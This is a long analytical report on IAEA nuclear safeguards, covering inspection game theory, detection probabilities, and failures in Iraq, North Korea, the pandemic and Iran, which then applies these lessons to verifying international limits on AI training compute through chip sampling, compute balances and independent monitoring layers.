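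If the IAEA always uses plan A, the State can take path 2 for an expected payoff of 0.75 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.40. If it always uses plan B, the State can take path 1 for the same expected payoff. If the IAEA instead chooses between the plans with a secret coin toss, it has a 55% chance of detecting path 1 and a 45% chance of detecting path 2. The State's expected payoffs are −0.10 for path 1 and about −0.04 for path 2. Compliance has an expected payoff of −0.01 because of false alarms, so it is the State's best choice. This remains true if the IAEA chooses at random and uses plan A with any probability between 41% and 53%.

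Listner and colleagues define effectiveness as 100% plus the inspectorate's equilibrium payoff, on a scale where an undetected violation costs 1. Here the IAEA's payoff is −0.2 × 0.05 = −0.01, so effectiveness is 99%. That figure is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example | State's best response | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| None | Comply | 99% |
| Plan A detects path 1 with a probability of only 50% | Violate | 21% |
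| The State loses 0.5 instead of 1 if caught | Violate | 25% |
| All four detection probabilities are half as high | Violate | 13% |

The 80% for plan A came from multiplying the probabilities of missing each step on the three-step path, which assumes that the misses are independent. Without that assumption, plan A can guarantee only 50%. The model's advice about the whole State could therefore depend on whether the misses are independent. Effectiveness also falls from 99% to 25% when the State's loss changes, even though the detection probabilities stay the same. This is because effectiveness in this model measures deterrence as well as detection, and deterrence depends on how much the State fears being caught.

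In *Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA's State-Level Concept*, Niemeyer, Listner and colleagues (2015) tested the method on a hypothetical State. They used a spreadsheet for the inputs, and software to list and rank the paths. *A strategic model for state compliance verification* (Listner, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2016) extended the approach to arms control and disarmament treaties. The model can also search a range of budgets for the cheapest plan that achieves a chosen effectiveness.

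### Estimating detection at secret sites

The model needs a detection probability for every step, including those at secret sites. Many specialists thought the probability of detection at secret sites was impossible to estimate, because a secret plant could be anywhere and nobody knows in advance which clue will reveal it. Listner and colleagues replied that the IAEA must still divide its budget between declared and undeclared sites and needs an explicit basis for doing so. They suggested four ways to estimate the probabilities.

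The simplest method borrows a figure from declared plants. If a full set of measures detects a violation there with a probability of 90%, analysts assume that a full set would do the same for secret sites, and that half the measures would give 45%. Listner and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers are almost impossible to validate. The scaling is also generous, because two halves with detection probabilities of 45% can add up to 90% only if they never detect the same violation. If their misses were independent, the total would be about 70%.

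Another approach uses Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability from new evidence. Analysts start with a prior probability that the State has a secret plant, then update it by comparing how likely the available information would be with and without one. If the updated probability exceeds a threshold, they raise an alarm. They can simulate many cases to estimate how often this process would miss a real plant.

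Suppose the prior probability that a State has a secret plant is 1%, and a certain purchase would occur in 60% of States with such a plant and 5% of those without. Learning of the purchase raises the probability to about 11%. A second clue of equal strength would raise it to 59% if the clues were independent, but it might add nothing if both came from the same informant.

The choice of prior is politically difficult. If the prior were 10% instead of 1%, the first clue alone would raise the probability to 57%. Two States with identical evidence but different priors could therefore fall on opposite sides of a 50% threshold. Listner and colleagues write that equal treatment would require the same prior for every State, although this would hardly reflect reality.

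Analysts could estimate the non-detection probability more directly from historical cases, by dividing the number of undetected violations by the total number of violations. Larrimore lists only five States that raised fact-based concerns about compliance: Iraq, North Korea, South Africa, Libya and Iran. If two of five violations had gone undetected, the estimate would be 40%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5% to 85%. The estimate would also be biased, because the count leaves out violations that nobody ever discovers.

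The last suggestion is to examine how the IAEA handles information. Listner and colleagues divide the work into planning, collection, processing, analysis and dissemination, and estimate the chance of an error at each stage. A clue has to survive all five stages, so the overall detection probability is the product of the chances of success. If each stage has a 10% chance of losing the clue and the errors are independent, it is:

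0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

When every stage in a chain must succeed, dependence between the stages can raise the detection probability. Here it would be 90% if the same clues were lost at every stage, but only 50% if each stage lost different clues. On an acquisition path, shared failures reduce the detection probability because one success is enough.

None of these methods can establish that a secret conversion plant has, for example, a 50% chance of detection. Analysing the agency's own work is probably the most useful method for improving that work, because staff can test individual stages. They could add invented clues to a set of real information and see how many reach the people who need them. The results would still depend on how closely the invented clues resembled those a State would leave.

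### The dispute over State-level planning

In September 2013, several member States questioned the concept at the IAEA's Board of Governors. The agency held six technical meetings over the following year and published its 2014 document in reply. Some objections to State-level planning concern the quality of the analysis, and others fairness.

Estimates of how long a path would take are uncertain and open to bias, which affects detection as well as the ranking of paths. Suppose analysts expect a State to need two years to build a secret reprocessing plant. They search for it once a year on a random date, and each search has a 50% chance of success. If the searches miss independently, the analysts have a 75% chance of finding the plant before it is finished. But if the State can build it in eight months, a search has only a two-thirds chance of taking place in time, and the detection probability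 falls to 33%.

The old criteria avoided this error because their time limits allowed for the possibility that any State could process diverted material. The IAEA has kept part of that protection. It promised that accountancy would remain at the core of safeguards and that it would continue to concentrate on material close to weapons use. In States where it had not yet concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use, activities based on the criteria would remain the main way to meet objectives at declared sites. A poor estimate would therefore do the most damage where the agency had already relaxed its routine checks or was looking for secret plants.

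The grades and rankings also depend on expert judgement. Jeong and Lee describe the methods they reviewed as inherently subjective but still useful. In response, the IAEA standardises the work through written guidance, committee review of new approaches and now Pathfinder. The 2018 proposal *Developing a Tool for Acquisition Path Analysis and Strategy (TAPAS)* argued that a transparent and reproducible method would also help the agency treat States consistently.

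Standard procedures can stop two groups of analysts from reaching different conclusions about the same facts, but not from making the same mistake. If the standard guidance underestimates how easily a State can build a small reprocessing plant, every State-level approach will contain that error. Analysts could at least repeat the calculation with a range of grades and completion times and check whether the priorities change.

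The objection about fairness is that individual plans could lead the IAEA to inspect some States more closely for political reasons. Larrimore recalls that agency planners adopted the phrase "differentiation without discrimination" as a guiding principle early in the move to integrated safeguards. The 2014 document limits the differences to six factors:

- the State's type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion the agency has drawn about it
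- its nuclear fuel cycle and technical capabilities
- the capabilities of its national or regional accounting system
- the agency's ability to use particular measures there
- the State's cooperation with the agency
- the agency's experience of safeguards in the State

The IAEA says it assesses these factors objectively, excludes political considerations and does not intend to shift inspections from one group of States to another. The capability factors are fairly easy to defend, since a State without a reactor has fewer acquisition paths than one with a reactor and a hot cell. Cooperation is harder to judge objectively. A State might believe it has a legal right to refuse a voluntary request, while the agency might treat the refusal as a reason for more checks.

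Sylvester, Boyer and Murphy propose defining equal treatment by results. The highest-priority paths in every State would have to meet the same standard of coverage, while lower-priority paths would have lower targets. Two States could then receive very different numbers of inspections without discrimination. Sylvester later joined the IAEA and co-wrote the Pathfinder paper, which also describes standard coverage goals.

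This is a reasonable definition, but States cannot easily check whether the IAEA follows it, because each State-level approach is an internal IAEA document. The agency consults a State about its own approach, particularly the inspections, but the State still cannot compare its treatment with another State's. Publishing all the targets would allow the comparison, but would also show each State which of its paths the IAEA covers least.

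## Failures that affected several measures at once

Multiplying each measure's chance of missing a violation assumes that no common cause makes several measures fail together. Several did fail together in Iraq, in Iran and during the COVID-19 pandemic. In North Korea, by contrast, the measures drew on sources separate enough to expose a false declaration.

Measures can share several kinds of weakness. A shared blind spot is a kind of violation that none of them could detect, even if they all worked perfectly. A shared physical cause, such as a closed border or a bombing, stops several of them from working. If they share a legal basis, one government decision can end them all. The IAEA's rule of functional independence addresses failures and tampering in pairs of devices, but not blind spots or legal decisions.

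### Iraq before 1991

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They compared the reactor fuel there with Iraq's records and found no sign that any was missing, which was correct for the fuel Iraq had declared.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA much wider powers in Iraq. Inspectors then uncovered a large programme to enrich uranium for weapons, with plants at sites that Iraq had never declared. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that routine inspections did not cover. Iraqi scientists had also separated a few grams of plutonium there, partly from fuel they had secretly irradiated in a safeguarded reactor.

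Accountancy, seals and inspections all relied on Iraq's declaration. It listed the items inspectors checked, and it determined what they sealed and largely which buildings they entered. None of the three measures therefore covered a plant that Iraq had not declared.

Suppose three measures each have a 50% chance of detecting a diversion of declared material, and their misses are independent. Together they detect 87.5% of such diversions but no secret plants. If half of all violators divert declared material and the other half build secret plants, the average detection probability is about 44%. A fourth measure of the same kind raises it only to 47%, while a separate source with a 20% chance of revealing a secret plant raises it to 54%. The separate source matters more against a State that chooses its route, because without it the State can reduce its risk of detection to zero by building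 a secret plant.

In 1990, Iraq also began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared, safeguarded reactor fuel and make a weapon before inspectors could raise an effective alarm. The bombing of Tuwaitha in January 1991 stopped the work. Inspectors would probably have noticed the missing fuel at their next visit, but visits were about six months apart.

The discovery led to a review called Programme 93+2. According to Larrimore, the IAEA's Board of Governors approved new measures under its existing legal authority in 1995 and the model additional protocol in 1997. The agency later adopted the State-Level Concept, partly in response to the same weakness. The Board also wanted to learn of new plants sooner. The old rule normally required a State to send a plant's design no later than 180 days before the plant was due to receive nuclear material. The new rule, called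 modified Code 3.1, requires the State to send the design as soon as it decides to build.

Although these changes lengthen the declaration, the State can still omit a plant from it. The blind spot shrinks mainly when the IAEA can use information that the State doesn't control. Larrimore recalls that Iran failed to report an import of 1,800 kg of uranium in 1991, and that China, the supplier, confirmed it in late 2002. That much natural uranium contains about 13 kg of uranium-235, or one-sixth of an SQ. The supplier's records revealed the import 11 years later, even though it was too small for a detection goal of one SQ to cover.

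### North Korea in 1992

North Korea's safeguards agreement entered into force in April 1992. In its first declaration, the government reported about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged fuel rods in a single campaign in 1990. Inspectors then had to check whether the declared plutonium was there and whether the declaration was complete.

They wiped surfaces in the plant where North Korea had separated the plutonium and had laboratories analyse the particles. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows the plutonium's age. If R is the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241, and the slow decay of americium is ignored, the age in years is:

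t = 14.3 × ln(1 + R)/ln 2

The ratio is about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. The samples indicated separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991, but the particles should all have been the same age if they came from one campaign in 1990.

Inspectors also compared the plutonium with the waste, because plutonium and waste from the same batch of fuel should contain the same mixture of plutonium isotopes. Some plutonium had no matching waste, and some waste had no matching plutonium, which suggested that more of both existed elsewhere.

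Satellite images from the United States showed two sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste, and signs that North Korea had tried to hide one of them. An error in dating the particles could not have caused an error in reading the images, or vice versa. The images also required no access to North Korea.

The sources were not completely independent. The particles and waste came from places that North Korea let inspectors enter, and contamination could have affected both. American laboratories analysed some of the samples, so the US government had a part in two of the three lines of evidence. An error that affected both the samples and the images would have made their agreement weaker evidence than it seemed.

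The evidence from independent sources showed that the declaration was wrong, but not whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. To find out, the IAEA needed North Korea's permission, and in February 1993 it asked for a special inspection of the two sites. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA later made environmental sampling a regular measure and began using commercial satellite images.

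### The travel limits of 2020

In 2020, COVID-19 closed borders and grounded flights in many States at once. Inspections, repairs and seal replacement differ technically, but all require people to travel. Unlike a refusal by one State, the travel limits also prevented the IAEA from making up for work lost in one country by sending staff to another.

The IAEA said it still carried out its most urgent field work and reached safeguards conclusions for all the States concerned. It postponed less urgent tasks, chartered aircraft for the first time, and had inspectors wait out quarantine periods before they started work. Staff at its regional offices in Tokyo and Toronto were already closer to some facilities. Cameras and other unattended equipment continued to record, and some sent their data to Vienna.

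This is the agency's own account of its performance, but it is plausible because much of the evidence could be collected later. If a State had emptied four of the 200 plutonium containers in the earlier example, a sample of 88 would have had the same 90% chance of including an emptied one in August as in April. The delay would not have lowered the detection probability, but with a timeliness goal of one month, an alarm in August could have been too late to matter.

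Evidence can also disappear between inspections. If inspectors could not visit a hot cell for 120 days, and traces of misuse lasted 30 days, a State could have misused it during the first 90 days without leaving anything for them to find. Seals and cameras were the best protection against this, provided that they covered the relevant equipment and did not need repair. The IAEA responded mostly with new travel arrangements, which reduced the shared dependence on commercial flights but not the need for people on site.

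### Iran from 2021 to 2026

Iran had accepted more monitoring than its safeguards agreement required. It applied an additional protocol without ratifying it, and it let the IAEA install extra cameras and other equipment under a 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers. These measures had different technical weaknesses, but Iran could end all of them by withdrawing its consent. Military attacks later affected the inspections that remained.

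| Date | Event | What the IAEA lost |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Iran stopped applying the additional protocol and modified Code 3.1 | Visits under the protocol, early designs of new plants, access to centrifuge workshops |
| June 2022 | Iran began removing 27 cameras | Images of centrifuge production, uranium mines and storage sites |
| June 2025 | Israel and the United States attacked nuclear sites | All inspections, at least temporarily |
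| July 2025 | An Iranian law suspended cooperation | Access without new political agreement |
| February 2026 | Israel and the United States attacked again | Inspections that had resumed at undamaged sites |

After February 2021 the cameras continued to record, but the IAEA could not see the recordings. The IAEA (2022) reported that inspectors serviced the equipment every three months while the data stayed in Iran under seal. The IAEA could therefore use the recordings only if Iran later released them. An incident at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj in June 2021 damaged some equipment and destroyed data. Crisis Group quotes the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, as telling the Board that confidence in continuity of knowledge "had been declining over time".

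On 8 June 2022 the Board censured Iran over nuclear material at three undeclared sites. A day later, Grossi announced the removal of the 27 cameras, according to Gambrell (2022), in *Iran Pulls U.N. Nuke Cameras in Possible "Fatal Blow" to Deal*. World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras* reports that he said the agency had three to four weeks to restore its monitoring, after which it could no longer reconstruct what had happened as accurately as the 2015 deal required.

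Reliability figures for the cameras could not have predicted this loss. Unlike the faulty cameras of 2000, which shared a component, these devices shared a legal basis. Using different types of device would not have helped, because the same political decision could remove them all.

The attacks of June 2025 were a physical cause of such a failure. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to the Board, states that the agency stopped its work when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July, Iran's president signed the law suspending cooperation. An agreement on how to resume inspections followed in September, but Iran declared it terminated in November. By then inspectors had returned to some undamaged sites, but the attacks of February 2026 stopped their work again.

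Inspectors also lost access to facilities that were not damaged. According to the IAEA, the June 2025 attacks left 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities unaffected. In the period covered by the agency's June 2026 report, inspectors visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which accounts for three of the 13. Danger from the fighting may explain some of the other missed visits. Iran told the agency in February 2026 that attacks and threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". But France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States argued in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), their September statement to the Board, that no current technical or safety reason kept inspectors out.

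### What the IAEA can still see in Iran

Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. At 60%, the stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 SQs. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the agency has said it believes more than 200 kg is still at one site, but it cannot check.

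By November 2026, inspectors had been unable to verify the stock for 17 months, while the timeliness goal for unirradiated highly enriched uranium is one month. The latest inspections had again covered only Bushehr. The IAEA's November report stated that the agency could not conclude that no diversion had occurred, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Grossi proposed gradual technical steps to let inspectors return. Later that month, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, replied that the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

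Commercial satellite images are the main source that remained available after both the attacks and Iran's decisions. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. In March, two days after Iran reported an attack on a heavy water plant, images confirmed severe damage there. But images can't show what a vehicle is carrying or how much uranium is in a tunnel. The agency responded to the traffic by asking for an inspection.

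Satellites are even less useful when the agency doesn't know where to look. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. Iran later said that the plant had also been attacked. The IAEA could not check this because it did not know the plant's exact location, and it still did not know in November 2026, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Modified Code 3.1 would have required Iran to supply design information when it decided to build the plant. Iran's suspension of the code in 2021 therefore also weakened satellite monitoring, which had seemed to need no cooperation from Iran.

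Renewed access would not immediately restore the old detection probabilities. Inspectors need a list of items before they can draw a random sample, and Iran has not provided an updated one for the bombed sites. Some material may also be buried or dispersed. If inspectors had full access but could estimate the 265 kg of uranium-235 only with a standard deviation of 10%, they would have about a 24% chance of detecting a loss of 25 kg (one SQ) at a 5% false alarm probability.

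### Losing access and missing a diversion

In Iraq, inspectors carried out their planned checks and reported satisfactory results, so the IAEA's conclusions gave no reason to look for secret plants. In Iran, the agency knew at once that the cameras were gone and the inspections had stopped. The agency can tell governments when a loss of access leaves it without a result, but a missed diversion produces false reassurance.

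A State that refuses inspections therefore trades the risk of being caught diverting material for the near certainty that everyone will know it refused. If a State gains 1 from a successful diversion and loses 1 if inspectors catch it, a 90% detection probability gives it an expected payoff of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. If it refuses inspections and then diverts undetected, its expected payoff is 1 − c, where c is what it loses by refusing. A high detection probability deters this State only if c is greater than 1.

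Those consequences depend on governments. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 for failing to cooperate with an investigation of undeclared sites, but reported it to the Security Council only on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), further action there was unlikely because Russia and China, which can veto it, opposed the decision. Iran had come under renewed UN sanctions in 2025, but these resulted from the dispute over the 2015 deal.

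A refusal is also weak evidence of diversion if the State has other reasons to refuse. Suppose there is initially a 10% chance that a State is diverting material. If diverters are nine times as likely as other States to refuse inspections, a refusal raises the chance to 50%. After an attack, many States might refuse, whether or not they were hiding anything. If diverters were only 1.5 times as likely to refuse, a refusal would raise the chance to 14%. The IAEA's statement that it cannot rule out diversion is therefore not a finding that Iran has diverted uranium.

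A partial loss of access can resemble normal operation for months. From 2021 to 2022, Iran let the cameras run but kept their recordings, so the agency could still hope to recover the missing knowledge. It could not tell how much it had already lost until it examined the equipment or the data.

### Violations that nobody discovered

These episodes show that several measures can fail together, but not how often they do. Specialists know about Iraq's programme largely because a war gave inspectors extraordinary powers. Without the war, Iraq might still appear in the records as a State with satisfactory inspections. A violation that every measure missed, and that no outside event exposed, would look the same in those records as compliance.

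In principle, analysts can use two lists of discovered violations to estimate how many are missing from both. Suppose inspectors discover six violations and intelligence agencies discover eight, with four on both lists, for a known total of ten. Inspectors found half of the eight on the intelligence list, so if the two sources are independent, they probably found about half of all violations. That suggests a total of 12, two of which nobody has discovered.

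But suppose inspectors found two of the four shared cases only because intelligence agencies told them where to look. Without those tips, they would have found four violations, including two of the eight on the intelligence list. The known total would still be ten, but the estimated total would be 16, with six undiscovered. Cooperation between the sources therefore makes the estimate of undiscovered violations too low. The estimate also leaves out violations that neither source can detect.

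If the risk of detection deters a State from starting a weapons programme, inspectors find nothing, just as they find nothing when they miss a secret programme. A long record without alarms is therefore consistent with effective safeguards, with States that never intended to cheat, and with measures that all miss the same violations.

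## What verification of AI compute could borrow

In Iraq, IAEA inspectors checked what the government had declared and missed undeclared plants. Verifying limits on artificial intelligence (AI) would involve a similar problem, and many verification proposals borrow from nuclear safeguards. Most of these proposals concern the training of large AI models, which takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Developers measure this work, or compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. An agreement might ban training runs above a certain number of FLOP, or require approval for them.

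Inspectors would monitor chips because the other ingredients of AI are harder to track. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that data and algorithms take up very little space and that electricity has many other uses. High-end AI chips are relatively specialised, and large numbers of them need a large building.

### The main proposals

The idea of sampling AI chips comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Under this plan, each chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would occasionally record a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The operator would keep a full record of every training run. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that the recorded training would have produced the snapshots they found. Governments would also track chips from the factory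 onwards, so that inspectors had a complete list to sample from.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) compared three kinds of nuclear agreement. The strongest verification system of each kind had no known major failures, although weaker predecessors had missed serious violations. Baker could not count violations that nobody discovered. He concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI treaties would be no worse than those States had already managed, and estimated that inspections would cost about as much as nuclear non-proliferation inspections, or less.

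*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) is more optimistic. It calls the IAEA's system a "vital role model" and cites the discoveries in North Korea and Iran as evidence that several layers of verification work in practice. But Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Those discoveries therefore support intelligence sharing at least as much as inspections.

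*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors locate the chips and that operators keep a register of the work each chip does. Inspectors would verify part of the register by repeating some of the work in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator would then argue that too few unverified chip-hours remained for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart say this argument is non-trivial to make with most methods of classifying a chip's work.

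Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification:

- security features built into the chips
- network taps, which record data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They call these layers "largely independent" and think each could eventually verify compliance by itself, but the technical layers still need substantial research and testing.

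*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) examines several possible agreements. According to IAPS's summary, the paper makes pessimistic technical and political assumptions so that its conclusions will be more robust. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares the IAEA's tools one by one with possible AI equivalents.

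Other recent work addresses parts of the problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that records the data entering and leaving a group of chips, but it does not cover undeclared chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) distinguishes measures that catch forbidden work while it runs from audits that catch false declarations afterwards.

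### Sampling chips

Item sampling transfers most directly, because a register of chips resembles an inventory of containers. Suppose a register lists 100,000 chips and a State has secretly moved 1,000 of them. By the IAEA's sample-size formula, inspectors would need to check 230 chips for a 90% chance of selecting at least one missing chip.

Data centres keep chips in servers, often eight to a server. Suppose the 1,000 chips vanish as 125 whole servers, and inspectors check every chip in each server they select. For a 90% detection probability, they need to select 229 of the 12,500 servers, which should hold 1,832 chips. Most of those checks are unnecessary, because seeing one chip is enough to show that the server is there. Checking one random chip in each of 229 servers gives the same 90%, and works about as well if the State removes chips one at a time. But if inspectors instead check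 all 232 chips in only 29 servers, the detection probability falls to about 25%.

Inspectors also have to recognise a substitute if the State leaves one behind. Suppose they have a 70% chance of recognising each substitute among the 230 chips they check. If their errors are independent, the detection probability is about 80%. If the substitutes all rely on the same trick, so that either all of them pass or none do, the detection probability is 63%, and checking more chips cannot raise it above 70%.

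Shavit's plan looks for chips that took part in a forbidden run, rather than for missing chips. Let r be the probability that a randomly selected chip holds evidence of the run, and β the acceptable non-detection probability. The number of checks is then:

n = ln β/ln(1 − r)

One of his examples is a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP on Nvidia H100 chips. Spread over a year, it would occupy 314 chips. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, it has about a 95% chance of saving at least one in a 30-day inspection period. For an owner with 100,000 chips, r is therefore 0.00314 × 0.95, or about 0.003. Detecting the run with 90% probability requires 771 checks a year, or about 63 every 30 days.

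The number of checks rises with the stock of chips and falls with the size of the run:

| Training run in Shavit's calculation | FLOP | Checks a year, 100,000 chips | Checks a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, a language model from 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| Projected model with 280 billion weights | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| Projected model with 1 trillion weights | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

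These figures apply to a run that reaches twice the legal limit. A snapshot taken before the run passes the limit does not prove a violation, because the operator could still have stopped before reaching it. Inspectors who want a 90% chance of catching runs of 10²⁵ FLOP must therefore plan for half that amount, which roughly doubles the number of checks.

Several companies or States could also each contribute a few chips to one run. Shavit addresses this by treating all the chips in the world as a single stock. For 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he estimated that inspectors would need to make 232,000 checks a year to detect a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. If one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 inspectors. He counted 280 at the IAEA in 2021.

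All these numbers hold only if the chips keep accurate logs. Random selection does not help if the firmware on every chip has the same flaw. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a State can use such a flaw to keep a run out of all the logs without leaving physical traces. The detection probability then falls from 90% to 72%. Ten times as many checks would still leave it just under 80%.

Shavit would look for physical signs of tampering during each inspection, but he recognises that a chipmaker could help a State by building a hidden weakness into the firmware. He would also have to exempt some chips from logging, because nobody can reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. The guarantee would cover only the chips that inspectors were allowed to monitor.

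### A compute balance

The equivalent of material unaccounted for (MUF) would be the compute that chips performed but no verified declaration explains. For one period, the balance could be:

Unaccounted compute = (number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation) − verified declared use

Utilisation is a chip's actual speed as a fraction of its peak speed. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) multiplies the same four quantities to calculate how much compute each cloud customer has used.

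Inspectors can count chips and measure running time fairly easily, but utilisation is much harder to determine. According to Baker and colleagues, it can vary from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the equipment and how well engineers have adapted the software. Inspectors cannot calculate it from power use alone, because the energy needed for each operation also depends on the type of calculation, the movement of data and the temperature. During training, chips may also repeat some calculations instead of fetching stored results, so they can perform more operations than the declared work appears to need.

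Take 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and an average utilisation of 40%. In a year they perform about 1.26 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the error in estimating utilisation is normally distributed, and there are no other errors, a test with a 5% false alarm probability gives these results:

| Standard deviation of total compute estimate | Detection of a hidden 10²⁶ FLOP run | Detection of a hidden 10²⁵ FLOP run |
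|---|---|---|
| 1% | almost 100% | 20% |
| 5% | 48% | 7% |
| 10% | 20% | 6% |

The difficulty is the same as at a large reprocessing plant, where a small percentage error hides many significant quantities. Having a large number of chips does not reduce the percentage error if the chips share the same error. For example, if inspectors misjudge how efficiently a common program runs, they make the same error for every chip that runs it.

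Compute also differs from plutonium because it can't be stored. An unused hour of chip time is gone, so a compute balance has no opening or closing inventory. Successive balances therefore lack the shared inventory error that cancels when inspectors add MUF values. If the error in estimating utilisation is the same every month, it adds up.

Baker and colleagues suggest assuming that the operator works efficiently, so that inspectors don't need a precise estimate of utilisation. Inspectors would then calculate how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken and look for any excess. Suppose that, in the example, the best achievable utilisation is 50% and an honest operator achieves 40%. Inspectors who assume 50% can account for only 80% of the chip-hours. The remaining 175 million would be enough for three runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, although nothing is hidden. Inspectors who assume 40% avoid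 this false alarm, but an operator who secretly reached 50% could use the same number of chip-hours for undeclared work.

Baker and colleagues propose helping honest operators become more efficient, so that inspectors could use the stricter figure. They also propose checking whether power use over time matches the declared work, since a change that improved efficiency might alter the pattern. They expect methods based on external sensors to be most useful where a fairly small fraction of undeclared compute isn't a major concern.

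A balance can also fail because both sides come from the same records. Under the export proposal, cloud companies would calculate customers' compute from their own records and support the totals with billing and utilisation data. If a company removed a job from all these records, the balance would still close. Nuclear inspectors guard against this by taking their own measurements. The equivalent for compute would be a power meter or network tap that the company does not control.

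Inspectors could check declared work by sampling it instead of relying on the balance. If a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is hidden behind false descriptions, about 8% of the work on the register is false. Inspectors who repeated 28 random segments of equal size would have a 90% chance of detecting a false one, provided that repeating it would reveal the falsehood. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, they would need to repeat 290 segments for the same chance. An operator who knew this would describe the permitted work truthfully and let the forbidden run appear as poor utilisation, just as a State can leave plutonium in MUF. Inspectors would then have to rely on the balance, and with a 5% error in it, their chance of detecting the larger run would be 48% instead of 90%.

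### Which measures can fail together

Functional independence, the IAEA's rule for dual containment and surveillance, may be the easiest idea to borrow, since nobody needs to know a detection probability to apply it. Designers would list what each pair of measures has in common:

| Pair of measures | What they could share |
|---|---|
| Activity log and location report from one chip | Vendor, firmware and private key |
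| Cloud company's usage logs and billing records | The company as data source |
| Chip register and a sample drawn from it | The list of chips |
| Network tap and power sensor | The computers that analyse their data, and the operator's description of the work |
| Chip log and power sensor from another supplier | The operator's description of the work |
| Power sensor and staff interviews | Access that the State can withdraw |

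A private key is a secret number that a chip uses to sign its messages. Scher and Thiergart identify this key as the main security problem for chips that report their own location, because anyone who extracted it could send false reports. If the chip signed its activity log with the same key, extracting the key would make the log untrustworthy too.

A chip log and a power sensor from another supplier come closer to functional independence, because a firmware flaw would not change the current flowing through a separate meter. But inspectors would still need to know what power use to expect. If they learned this by running the declared program on the same type of chip, a weakness built into that chip could mislead them about both the log and the power reading.

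Baker and colleagues use "largely independent" to mean something closer to functional independence than to statistical independence. They group similar measures into layers, each with its own assumptions and weaknesses. If each of the six layers had a 50% chance of detecting a given violation and their misses were statistically independent, the combined detection probability would be about 98%. Without statistical independence, it could be as low as 50%.

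Chips could carry a lock that stops them from running unapproved work, which would help against secret data centres. Baker and colleagues describe this lock as only partly redundant with the measures in other layers, because governments would first have to find the factories that make the chips, and perhaps older chips without locks, mostly by other means.

Staff can strengthen the technical layers, because someone asked to defeat a sensor may report it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model. If each had a 1% chance of reporting a violation and they decided independently, the probability of at least one report would be about 94%, compared with 18% for a team of 20. Real decisions would not be independent, since government threats could silence everyone at once. Baker and colleagues also warn that AI could reduce the number of people a project needs, which would weaken both whistleblowing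 and interviews.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds a substantial but narrowing gap between the methods cloud companies use to confirm what a chip is running and methods that could resist a State with physical access to the chip. A security feature that works well commercially may therefore have a much lower detection probability when used to verify a treaty.

### Paths to a forbidden training run

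Acquisition path analysis can also be applied to AI. In outline, three paths to a forbidden run might be:

| Path | Main steps | Measures that could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Declared data centre | Hide the run within permitted work | Repeated work segments, power sensors, network taps, interviews |
| Secret data centre | Obtain chips, set up the site, train the model | Chip sampling, supply records, satellite images, intelligence |
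| Both kinds of site | Do forbidden research at a small secret site, then train at a declared one | Review of training methods and data, interviews, intelligence |

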